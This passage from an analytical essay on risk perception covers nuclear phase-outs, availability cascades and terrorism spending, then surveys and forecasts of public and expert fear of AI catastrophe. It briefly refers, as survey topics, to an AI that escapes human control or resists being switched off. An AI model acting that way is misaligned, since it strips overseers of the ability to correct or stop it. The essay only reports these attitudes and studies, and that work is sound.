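Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show that stopping the reactors was an overreaction. The shutdown could only prevent deaths from a future accident, not those that had already occurred at Fukushima. Judging the decision therefore requires comparing the deaths from higher prices with the expected deaths from continuing to run the reactors. The accident had given people a reason to raise the second figure, at least until engineers had checked whether other plants had similar weaknesses. That could justify a temporary shutdown more easily than a permanent one.

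Germany had no accident of its own, but it shut almost half its nuclear capacity in 2011 and planned to close the rest by 2022. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, put the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution. As Deschenes (2022) explains in *Out of phase*, they trained an algorithm on data from 2010 to 2019 to predict each power plant's hourly output. They then compared its predictions with and without the closed reactors, and found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost power.

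Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes an earlier version of the study, which estimated 1,100 extra deaths and a total cost of about $12 billion a year. Deaths made up over 70 per cent of that cost, which implies a value of at least $7.6 million per death. The result depends on how much coal Germany would have burned with its reactors running, how deadly the pollution is and the value assigned to each death.

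Jarvis and his colleagues concluded that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the phase-out worthwhile. If an accident would cost €600 billion and safety were the only benefit, the closures would have to reduce the yearly chance of an accident by 1 in 200 to justify a yearly cost of €3 billion, or by 1 in 75 to justify €8 billion. Those chances are thousands of times higher than the official American estimate for the worst credible accident, though critics thought that estimate was stated with far too much confidence.

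The authors think psychological biases probably played a part, but they infer this from the balance of costs and benefits, not from what Germans believed. Deschenes acknowledges that the benefits are hard to measure because they include less nuclear waste as well as fewer accidents. He also notes that the German anti-nuclear movement dates from the 1970s, and that 81 per cent of residents supported the phase-out in 2015. Many of them may have objected to nuclear power long before Fukushima, for reasons that a better estimate of the accident risk would not change.

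### How news and politics amplify fear

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, a shortcut called the availability heuristic. In 1999 the economist Timur Kuran and Sunstein described how this shortcut can spread fear through a society, in what they called an availability cascade. For example, a few residents might say that a factory is making them ill, and a newspaper reports their complaints. Readers now find it easier to imagine the danger, and some speak up, which others take as further evidence. Sceptics may keep quiet so as not to seem callous. Soon thousands of people are worried, though most are relying on the same few complaints.

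Roger Kasperson, Slovic and others proposed a related theory, the social amplification of risk, in 1988. They compared journalists, officials and campaigners to amplifiers, which strengthen some signals about a hazard and weaken others before passing them on. The public's response can then have "ripple effects" far from the original event, such as lost sales, new laws and distrust of similar technologies. The theory is useful for describing what happened after Three Mile Island, but it is hard to test because it is consistent with any hazard being either amplified or played down.

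Some people have a financial interest in amplifying a fear. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, studied the slowdown in reactor construction that followed the 1986 Chernobyl disaster and was sharpest in democracies. In the United States, fossil-fuel companies gave more to congressional campaigns after the accident. The same politician was more likely to vote against nuclear power after receiving such donations. This link did not exist before Chernobyl. Newspapers that carried more fossil-fuel advertising began to publish more anti-nuclear articles than other papers. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power, but were no more likely than other members to raise other questions of public safety.

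This evidence suggests that policy after a disaster is a poor measure of public fear, though it doesn't prove that donations changed votes, since companies may have given money to politicians who were already changing their minds. Makarin and colleagues also estimate that the slowdown led to the loss of 318 million years of life through air pollution, but they warn against taking this figure literally. They could not calculate how many lives the slowdown saved by preventing accidents. It may also have caused some accidents, because countries kept old reactors running past their planned retirement dates, and older reactors had more incidents.

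Sunstein points out that politicians can exploit probability neglect for public-spirited as well as selfish reasons. They may draw attention to a neglected danger by describing its worst outcome, whether or not the danger warrants the attention.

### Love Canal, Alar and terrorism

Zeckhauser and Sunstein argue that governments neglect probability much as individuals do, and their examples include Love Canal, Alar and terrorism. Love Canal was a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, beside a site where a company had buried chemical waste. Residents' alarm grew in the late 1970s, and the government eventually relocated hundreds of families. Alar was a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. After a television programme warned in 1989 that it could cause cancer, many parents stopped buying apples and the manufacturer withdrew Alar from use on food.

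Love Canal did contain toxic waste, and the US Environmental Protection Agency considered Alar a probable human carcinogen. The dispute was about how much harm they would do. Residents who see many illnesses near a waste site can easily be wrong about the cause, because some neighbourhoods will have unusually many illnesses by chance. But officials who reassure them may not know the cause either, in which case even Sunstein might excuse residents who plan for the worst.

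Whether a precaution is reasonable also depends on what people give up for it. A parent who bought pears instead of apples for a few months gave up very little, so even a small risk of cancer could justify the switch. Apple growers lost much more, and a fair account would include their losses. Moving hundreds of families needs a stronger justification than buying different fruit.

Terrorism is a better-documented case of high spending. Ayton and colleagues cite an analysis estimating that the increase in US homeland security spending after September 11 cost between $64 million and $600 million per life saved. Regulators usually regard $1 million to $10 million as reasonable. To meet the $10 million standard, the spending would have had to save 6 to 60 times as many lives as the analysts assumed, though nobody can observe how many attacks it deterred.

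Security measures can have benefits besides stopping attacks. In his article on terrorism, Sunstein argues that public fear is itself a harm, and that governments should reduce even unjustified fear if the benefits exceed the costs. A visible guard might save lives by reassuring a nervous family enough to fly instead of drive, even if the guard never stops an attack. But if Blalock and his colleagues are right about airport delays, long security queues could lead to more deaths by making people drive instead.

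### Hurricanes and climate change

People also ignore serious warnings. Some residents of New Orleans stayed in their homes as Hurricane Katrina approached in 2005, and some people underreacted to Hurricane Sandy in 2012. In his essay on neglect, Sunstein blames, among other things, the belief that disasters happen to other people and a reluctance to think about unpleasant things. The availability heuristic can also make people complacent. Someone who remembers officials ordering precautions that proved unnecessary may conclude there is nothing to fear this time. Complacency can spread through a social group, as alarm does.

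In 2007 Sunstein compared American responses to terrorism and climate change, both of which he regarded as possible catastrophes. The United States had spent enormous sums to fight terrorism but had done very little about climate change. He thought Americans were roughly weighing costs against benefits. They expected action against terrorism to protect them soon, but thought action on climate change would be expensive and would mostly benefit other people or later generations.

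In his view, psychology influenced that comparison. Everyone could picture the September 11 attacks, and there were identifiable culprits to be angry with. Climate change had no comparable event, and much of its harm lay in the future. Relying on vivid examples could therefore produce too much action against terrorism and too little on climate change. But an American who cares much less about future generations than about her own might defend both responses, so the contrast alone doesn't prove that she has misjudged either risk.

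### Judging precautions afterwards

Most of these examples have a selection problem. Writers usually judge responses in hindsight, calling them overreactions if the feared disaster didn't happen and underreactions if it did. Travellers who avoided planes in late 2001 did not know whether there would be more attacks. Ayton and his colleagues note that a man tried to blow up an American airliner 14 weeks after September 11, and that four attempted bombings in London failed two weeks after the July attacks. If these attempts had succeeded and others had followed, avoiding planes and underground trains might have looked wise.

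This uncertainty doesn't excuse every choice. Driving 12 miles is as dangerous as flying from Boston to Los Angeles, and the whole drive is about 3,000 miles, or 250 times as far. Driving all the way would therefore have been safer only if flying had become more than 250 times as dangerous as usual. A traveller could have seen that this was unlikely without knowing the future, but only if she knew the ordinary risks, which few people do.

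For many policies, the probability is much harder to estimate. A government might receive 20 separate warnings, each with a 1 in 20 chance of being right. If preventing each disaster costs $1 billion and a disaster would cost $50 billion, acting on all the warnings costs $20 billion and prevents an expected loss of $50 billion, so the policy is worthwhile. But at least 19 of the precautions will probably have been unnecessary. If the other one works, no disaster happens there either, and critics may conclude that the government wasted its money 20 times. After years of costly repairs to old software, few important computer systems failed on January 1, 2000, and people still disagree about how many of the repairs were necessary.

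Examples of neglect have the opposite bias. Katrina is famous because the levees failed, while few people remember the storms that residents ignored, wisely or not, and that did little damage. Collecting more famous cases of either kind therefore won't show whether people overreact more often than they underreact. Researchers would need to list warnings before anyone knew the outcome, record how likely each disaster seemed at the time, and compare what people spent on precautions with the losses they could reasonably have expected.

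## Surveys and message experiments on fear of AI

Researchers have studied fear of AI by asking people to rate AI, showing them alarming headlines and polling them about their worries. They can't study the aftermath of an AI catastrophe the way they studied the aftermath of September 11 or Fukushima.

AI seems like the kind of hazard people would dread. In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) call it "prototypically high in novelty and low in perceived controllability", though they base this on theory and did not measure it. If they are right and Slovic's two dimensions predict fear, people should rate AI among the riskiest hazards.

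### AI among other hazards

In April 2025, Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues surveyed 300 Italian workers, about half of them in information technology, for *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The workers gave seven digital hazards an overall risk score from 1 to 7, then rated each on nine scales much like those used in 1978. The researchers averaged five of the scales into a score for dread risk and the other four into a score for unknown risk. For each hazard, the last two columns show how strongly these scores correlated with overall risk across workers.

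| Hazard | Overall risk | Dread risk | Unknown risk | Correlation, dread and overall risk | Correlation, unknown and overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of passwords and card details | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 | 0.30 | −0.14 |
| Identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 | 0.40 | −0.07 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 | 0.32 | −0.17 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 | 0.44 | −0.10 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 | 0.26 | −0.04 |
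| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 | 0.47 | −0.05 |
| Browsing the internet | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 | 0.42 | 0.12 |

AI was by far the least familiar of the seven and the only one to score above the midpoint of 4 for unknown risk. Its dread score was in the middle of the group. Yet the workers rated only internet browsing as less risky overall. People who dreaded AI more usually thought it riskier, but those who found it less familiar were no more likely to think it risky.

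Knowing about computers didn't make AI seem familiar either. Carbone and her colleagues sorted the workers into four groups by the similarity of their answers. In the group that rated its own security expertise highest, nearly four-fifths worked in IT, but AI still scored 4.07 for unknown risk, well above the next-highest hazard at 2.93.

However, the low risk score is weak evidence of how much people fear catastrophe. The questionnaire defined AI as software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images or video, and didn't mention machines escaping human control. Four of the other six hazards were crimes, such as identity theft, or malicious software, and a useful tool will usually seem safe compared with these.

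In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) had people rate 1,004 possible sources of risk, including AI, nuclear energy and vaccination, on the nine traditional scales. Two dimensions accounted for almost 80 per cent of the variation in the average ratings, but most of that came from the first, which resembled dread and correlated 0.82 with rated risk. The second explained only slightly more than the third, fourth or fifth. Newness and lack of knowledge had formed their own dimension on Slovic's map, but they did not clearly do so in this study. Treating AI's unfamiliarity as a separate reason for people to fear it may therefore be misleading.

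A survey on the security blog WeLiveSecurity (2017) listed AI with nuclear power, car accidents and 12 other hazards. Respondents rated only how much risk each posed to "human health, safety, or prosperity". A person who expected to lose her job to AI could give it a high score without dreading it.

### What Germans and AI researchers expect

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked about particular futures, including the end of humanity. They surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academics who worked on AI, most of them also in Germany. Each person saw 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years. They rated how likely each development was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and how positive or negative they would find it. The researchers converted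 all the answers to a scale from −100 to 100.

Averaged over all the statements, the public's risk rating was 35 and the experts' was 19. The public rated the developments as slightly more useless than useful (−5), while the experts rated them as more useful than useless (15). The experts also thought the developments more likely, so lower expectations of AI do not explain why they were less worried.

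Brauner and colleagues also estimated how much weight people gave to risks and benefits in their overall opinion of AI. A risk rating 10 points higher went with an overall opinion 3.6 points lower among the public and 2 points lower among experts. Benefits counted for more in both groups. A benefit rating 10 points higher went with an opinion 7 points higher among the public and 6.2 points higher among experts. The researchers concluded that experts give risk less weight than the public does.

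Their second analysis makes that less certain. When they compared the 71 statements instead of comparing people, 10 extra points of risk lowered the overall rating by about the same amount in both groups, 5 points among the public and 4.8 among the experts. As in the older rating studies, comparing people and comparing the things they rate can give different results.

The table gives the ratings for some of the more threatening statements, rounded to whole numbers.

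| Within ten years, AI … | Likelihood: public | Likelihood: experts | Risk: public | Risk: experts | Opinion if it happened: public | Opinion if it happened: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −20 | −76 | 42 | 31 | −43 | −81 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18 | −24 | 57 | 44 | −46 | −51 |
| divides society | 42 | 44 | 47 | 58 | −40 | −78 |
| destroys many jobs | 46 | 57 | 49 | 46 | −34 | 3 |
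| supervises our private life | 56 | 61 | 67 | 65 | −51 | −67 |

Both groups thought surveillance riskier than extinction. Someone who reacted only to how bad an outcome was would have rated extinction as the greater risk, so these ratings don't look like probability neglect. People seem to have given extinction a lower risk score because they thought it unlikely.

The public still rated the end of humanity as slightly less bad than surveillance when asked about a future that had already come true, where likelihood should no longer matter. Few people can really believe that, so some participants probably answered carelessly or didn't take the statement seriously. An average of −43 would result if 43 per cent of people chose the worst possible answer and the rest answered at random.

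Random answers average zero, so they would also have pulled the public's likelihood rating for extinction towards the middle of the scale. Part of the wide gap between the public and the experts on that statement may therefore be noise. Noise explains the ratings of human control less well, because the public's average was on the "likely" side and the experts' on the "unlikely" side. The expert figures are rough, though, since only about 25 experts rated each statement.

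### Reading about catastrophe

Some critics of AI companies argue that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim between February and June 2024. Most of the 10,800 participants were American, and the rest were British.

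Some participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about present harms such as biased decisions and misinformation, or five about AI's benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so the sets would sound alike.

The catastrophe headlines made people think AI slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. In the first experiment, the average rating rose by 0.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, or 7 per cent of the scale's range. In the third, it rose by 0.25 on the same scale and by 0.31 on a scale from 1 to 10, but the latter increase was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses.

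There was little sign that reading about catastrophe distracted people from AI's present harms. In the first experiment, catastrophe headlines made people see AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms. In the second, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of 10, but the result was just short of significance after correction. The third experiment, which was larger, found no such drop.

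People thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe, and AI more capable of causing them, regardless of what they had read. The University of Zurich's press release about the study, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, describes people as much more worried about present risks. But the analysis relied on ratings of capability, likelihood and impact, none of which is quite the same as worry. Someone might think biased hiring software is far more likely than extinction and still worry more about extinction.

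The ratings of impact are also hard to interpret, because a scale from 1 to 10 leaves little room to express how much worse the end of humanity would be than present harms. Someone who gives widespread job losses a 9 can rate the death of everyone only one point higher. People gave existential risks and present harms about the same score, but they may not consider them equally bad. The experiments therefore show that people consider a catastrophe less likely than present harms, but not whether their concern is in proportion to its expected loss.

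Many participants would already have come across the idea of dangerous AI in the news or in films, so the experiments measured only the effect of seeing five more headlines. They can't show how much years of coverage had already raised people's estimates.

### Messages that ask people to act

A warning can convince people without making them do anything about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for messages about AI that would make Americans more likely to sign a petition or contact a politician. The authors come from the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and openly want to build public pressure for regulation. They believe that AI could cause human extinction, so they had no obvious wish to find that warnings about it fail.

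The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In October 2025, 1,063 people each answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and people picked the most and the least compelling. This format prevents people from rating every message as very important, as they often do when they score messages one at a time.

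Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall and ranked last or second-last in most population groups. Among people aged 18 to 24, they ranked fourth out of six themes.

The method only ranks messages against each other, so extinction could come last even if it moved many people. Jobs could also come first even if hardly anyone went on to sign a petition. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Each theme had three messages, so one badly written message could pull down the result for its whole theme. A message about an AI therapist accounted for much of mental health's poor result.

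Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that extinction messages are weak because people avoid reminders of death, struggle to imagine exponential growth, and have no personal experience to connect with a takeover by machines. The message test didn't examine any of these explanations. A simpler explanation is that people were unmoved because they thought extinction unlikely, which would fit the ratings that Hoes and Gilardi collected.

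Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about extinction, although both concern mass death. The researchers attribute this to current fears about global security. It may also help that people already know what such a weapon does. If so, the extinction message is weak because an AI takeover is vague, not because of the number of deaths.

### Concern, priority and support for rules

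Polls give very different impressions of how much people fear AI, depending on the question. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 71 per cent of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 77 per cent worried that it could be used to stir up political chaos. In several polls, around 60 per cent of respondents were concerned about losing control of AI.

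People who say they are concerned about AI may rarely think about it. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. It is easy to tell a pollster that you are concerned about something, but when you rank problems you also have to say which ones concern you less. Concern about AI also overlaps with other items on that list, since someone who fears losing her job to AI may count it as unemployment.

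People can want strong rules for AI without being afraid of it. Trippenbach and colleagues describe the public as broadly in favour of such rules. In a European survey that they cite, 84 per cent thought that AI at work needed careful management to protect privacy and keep decisions transparent, while over 60 per cent had a positive view of AI and robots in the workplace. Many people likewise approve of medicines and want them regulated. Support for regulation therefore doesn't prove that the public fears a catastrophe or is panicking.

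Even experts' concerns depend on more than how severe they think a harm would be. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 specialists, who each chose the three AI risks, out of 24, that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8 per cent chose them, compared with the 12.5 per cent each risk would have had if the choices had been spread evenly. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth for concern but twentieth for severity. That comparison is slightly uneven, because all the experts chose their main concerns but only specialists in a risk rated its severity.

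An average level of concern also hides large differences between people. Rafe and colleagues grouped 5,255 American adults by the similarity of their answers to nine questions about AI's risks. They labelled the largest group, 42.8 per cent, "Concerned Pragmatists". Another 29.1 per cent fell into "Extreme Alarm", 17.5 per cent were "Moderate Skeptics" and 10.6 per cent were "AI Ambivalent". The researchers chose these names, and a person in the "Extreme Alarm" group need not expect AI to kill anyone.

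The groups that were more concerned about AI also saw driving hazards such as speeding as more serious problems where they lived. Speeding is a familiar danger, so AI's novelty can't explain why the same people worry about both. They may be more anxious in general. Brauner and colleagues cite a study that linked fear of AI to neuroticism among both German and Chinese participants. Alternatively, some people may prefer the strongest answer on any questionnaire.

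### Whether familiarity reduces worry

If people fear AI because it is unfamiliar, their worry should fall as they get used to it. ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022 and its use grew quickly, so worry should have fallen in the following years.

On the whole, concern about AI did not fall as people became more familiar with it. Trippenbach and colleagues found that concern about losing control of AI held steady at about 60 per cent in polls from 2023 to 2025. Some other polls showed less concern about AI's harms or slightly more optimism, while some showed rising concern about particular harms, such as job losses and deepfakes. The polls came from different organisations and countries and asked different questions, so they could easily miss a modest change. But they show nothing like the steep fall one would expect if unfamiliarity were the main cause of worry.

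The average could also have stayed steady because two changes cancelled out. Using a chatbot may have reassured people while news of more capable systems alarmed them. AI was also changing, so getting used to the ChatGPT of 2023 did not make people familiar with later systems that could act on their own.

Comparing people who know AI well with people who don't may avoid this problem, since both groups see the same news, but the studies Brauner and colleagues cite have conflicting results. In one, people who knew more about ChatGPT tended to see AI as riskier. In others, people more familiar with AI trusted it more, and computer science students trusted it more than the public did. The experts in Brauner's own study saw less risk than the public, but people who thought AI was dangerous may have been less likely to make a career of it.

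The same kind of self-selection can make any comparison of AI users with non-users misleading. In a hypothetical town of 100 people, 60 worry about AI and 40 do not, and nobody ever changes their mind. At first, 15 of the worried people and 20 of the others use AI. Later, those numbers rise to 36 and 30.

| | Users who worry | Non-users who worry | Everyone who worries |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 15 of 35 (43%) | 45 of 65 (69%) | 60% |
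| Later | 36 of 66 (55%) | 24 of 34 (71%) | 60% |

In the first year, a pollster would find that users worry much less than non-users, and later she would find that worry had risen among users. She would be wrong to conclude from the first result that using AI calms people down, or from the second that it alarms them. To find out how using AI affects worry, she would have to question the same people before and after they started, and preferably choose at random who started first.

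People still rated nuclear power as highly catastrophic in 2013, which suggests that a hazard can become familiar and remain frightening. The same may be true of AI as people use it. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes every day is familiar with chatbots but has no experience of a machine that resists being switched off.

A person can learn a good deal about a chatbot's ordinary mistakes from a thousand harmless conversations, but very little about the chance of a catastrophe, just as someone learns little about a rare loss from a few draws of a gamble. A fall in worry therefore would not have shown that people had been too worried before.

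## Probability estimates of AI catastrophe

To find out whether people overestimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, researchers have to ask them for a probability, and the answer depends heavily on how they ask. A striking example comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which the Forecasting Research Institute had specialists and skilled forecasters estimate the chances of human extinction and other disasters. The institute also surveyed members of the public for comparison.

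### Five per cent or 1 in 15 million

According to the tournament's report, the public sample consisted of 912 college graduates. The median graduate put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5 per cent, and the chance that AI would cause it at 2 per cent.

In a follow-up survey of the same sample, the researchers asked for odds instead, in the form "1 in X". They also showed people ten events with known odds, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). The median estimate was now 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction through AI. These estimates were lower than in the first survey by factors of 750,000 and 600,000, respectively.

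Asking for percentages probably raises people's estimates because they tend to answer in whole numbers, and the smallest whole number above zero is 1. Someone who thinks extinction has a one-in-a-million chance would have to write 0.0001 per cent, which few people do. Most percentages in daily life, such as the chance of rain, are much larger than that. A graduate with a vague sense that extinction is unlikely may write 1, 5 or 10 because those numbers seem low on a scale that ends at 100.

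The odds version may push answers down in a similar way. Its examples suggest that a sensible X can run into the millions, and adding a zero takes one keystroke. Extinction also seems stranger than a particular baby growing up to be president, the 1-in-10-million example, so a person who judged by strangeness would choose an X a little above 10 million, as the median graduate did.

The researchers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell which mattered more. Readers of the institute's announcement suggested testing the two changes separately. One group could see the same rare events as percentages, with lightning at 0.0003 per cent, and another could answer in odds after seeing only common events, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6).

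The lower answer looks too low, even though people gave it after some help with small numbers. A mammal species typically lasts something like a million years, which implies about a 1 in 13,000 chance of extinction over 78 years. Humans are more widespread than most mammals, so their natural risk is probably smaller. But the graduates' odds were over a thousand times lower than 1 in 13,000, and they had to cover nuclear war and engineered diseases as well as natural causes.

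The higher answer, 5 per cent, also appears in *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, which describes an online survey of 395 Americans. Their median estimates of the chance of extinction were 1 per cent within 50 years, 5 per cent within 100 and 20 per cent within 500. People gave higher figures for longer periods, so they weren't writing down the same small number each time. But finding 5 per cent twice shows only that people in different samples give similar answers when asked for a percentage. The graduates' two answers can't both be right, and neither survey provides evidence about which is closer to the truth.

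### Whether the format affects experts

The institute did not test the odds version on the tournament's participants. An institute employee, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on them, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and the skilled forecasters were used to probabilities. That seems likely, but a much smaller effect could still matter. If the odds version lowered an expert's estimate of 3 per cent by a factor of 1,000 instead of 600,000, the estimate would still fall to about 1 in 33,000.

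Some forecasts suggest that skilled forecasters can use small percentages. Superforecasters are people selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report that the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction through AI by 2030 at 0.0001 per cent, or one in a million, which someone who felt obliged to choose a whole number could not have answered.

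The background material given to participants for the AI question listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, and four of them were exactly 5 per cent. One participant, who put the chance of extinction through AI at 22 per cent, suspected that others had treated the highest published estimates as a limit. If so, the list could have lowered some forecasts while raising others.

In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, written with the institute, Morris (2023) says that people usually ignore a tiny probability but give it too much weight once someone asks them to think about it. Morris cites Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper in support, but that paper is mostly about choices with known odds, so it is weak evidence that people would overestimate a tiny probability in a forecast.

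The institute planned to study such estimates by asking forecasters whether a danger was more likely than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning. It also planned to test forecasters in simulated worlds where the researchers know the true probabilities. The second test is more informative, because a forecaster could rank dangers consistently and still give each one a probability a thousand times too high. In 2025 the institute still listed better methods for forecasting low-probability events as future work.

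### Experts and superforecasters

The tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease or extinction risks in general. Over four stages they made forecasts, explained them in writing, argued in teams and revised them.

It is hard to pay forecasters for accuracy when nobody will know the answer until 2100, and impossible when the event would leave no one alive to be paid. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, discuss reciprocal scoring as a substitute, in which forecasters earn rewards for predicting one another's judgements. The tournament used this method for its long-range questions and also gave prizes for persuasive explanations.

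A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The table combines overall results from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* with the AI forecasts that Hadshar reports. The expert figures for AI come only from AI specialists.

| Median forecast for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
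|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe through AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction through AI | 3% | 0.38% |

When answering in percentages, the public sample of graduates first put the chance of extinction through AI at 2 per cent, which is lower than the specialists' estimate but higher than the superforecasters'.

The participants were not a representative sample of their professions. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways to do good and is very concerned about extinction. Only 9 per cent of the superforecasters had attended one. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and the experts who stayed to argue about extinction for months may have been unusually concerned about it.

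Four months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the results, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as good reasoners should. They think it is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their existing beliefs, and do so more freely when nobody can prove them wrong for decades. The strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme long-range forecasts, but not especially extreme short-range ones. They also overestimated how much risk other participants saw in AI.

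This is a reason to be suspicious of the highest estimates, but it also has an innocent explanation. Someone who expects dangerous AI to arrive in the 2040s should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Similarly, a doctor can tell a young smoker that he will probably be healthy next year but may well die early, without taking advantage of how long the second prediction will take to check. Forecasters who misjudge other people's opinions can also still be right about AI.

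Participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. This could happen even if the low estimates were no more accurate, because people often assume that others think as they do. In a group where most estimates are low, a person who makes this assumption will predict the others' forecasts better if their own estimate is also low.

The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. It reports that the concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. These figures are further apart than the tournament's medians partly because the organisers chose people for their disagreement.

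### The first results

By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. These questions covered short-term topics such as AI test scores, renewable energy and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups did much better than the public sample, but individually they beat neither a simple rule that assumed nothing would change nor one that extended the current trend.

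Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. Across the Olympiad and three other tests of AI, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent and experts 24.6 per cent.

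If an event with a forecast of 2.3 per cent happens, that is weak evidence that the forecast was too low, since about one in 43 such events should happen. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence. If the four results had been unrelated, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all of them happening. But they were closely related, because one unexpectedly large improvement in language models could have produced all four.

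The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, the experts by more. Both results seem to reflect the experts' tendency to expect faster change in general, so the AI results alone don't show that they are better forecasters overall.

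The institute also divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on these questions. The most accurate group was neither clearly more nor clearly less worried about the long-range risks than the others.

The underestimation of AI progress has only a limited effect on the extinction forecasts. Powerful AI may come sooner than the superforecasters thought, and those who gave a low risk partly because they expected slow progress should raise their estimates. The tournament gives some idea of how much. When superforecasters assumed that AI would match human abilities by 2070, their median estimate of extinction through AI by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent. (The first figure is lower than the one in the table because it comes from a separate set of answers.) The typical superforecaster would therefore have stayed well below the experts' 3 per cent even if certain of rapid progress.

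Most of the remaining disagreement is about what powerful AI would do, which a mathematics contest can't settle. A forecaster could be wrong about whether AI would win the gold medal and right about whether people would keep control of it, or the reverse. Morris points out that experts and superforecasters also agreed on many of the shorter-range questions but disagreed strongly about extinction, so the answers in 2030 may not show which group was right.

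Experts have had some success with long-range forecasts. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, checked forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons. This gives some support to trusting experts on AI, although the nuclear specialists had precedents to study, because several countries had already built the weapons.

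### Forecasts made in 2026

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began regularly surveying a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows that by spring 2026 the experts and superforecasters had similar expectations of AI's progress. Both groups gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence existed, meaning AI that outperforms most professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. If it came, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. So if the two groups differ on how dangerous AI is, expectations of slower progress can no longer explain much of the difference.

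The next survey, in May and June, asked about a catastrophe on the same scale as in the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's estimates under two assumptions about AI progress by 2030. If progress is slow, AI is only a capable assistant by then. If progress is rapid, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

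| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
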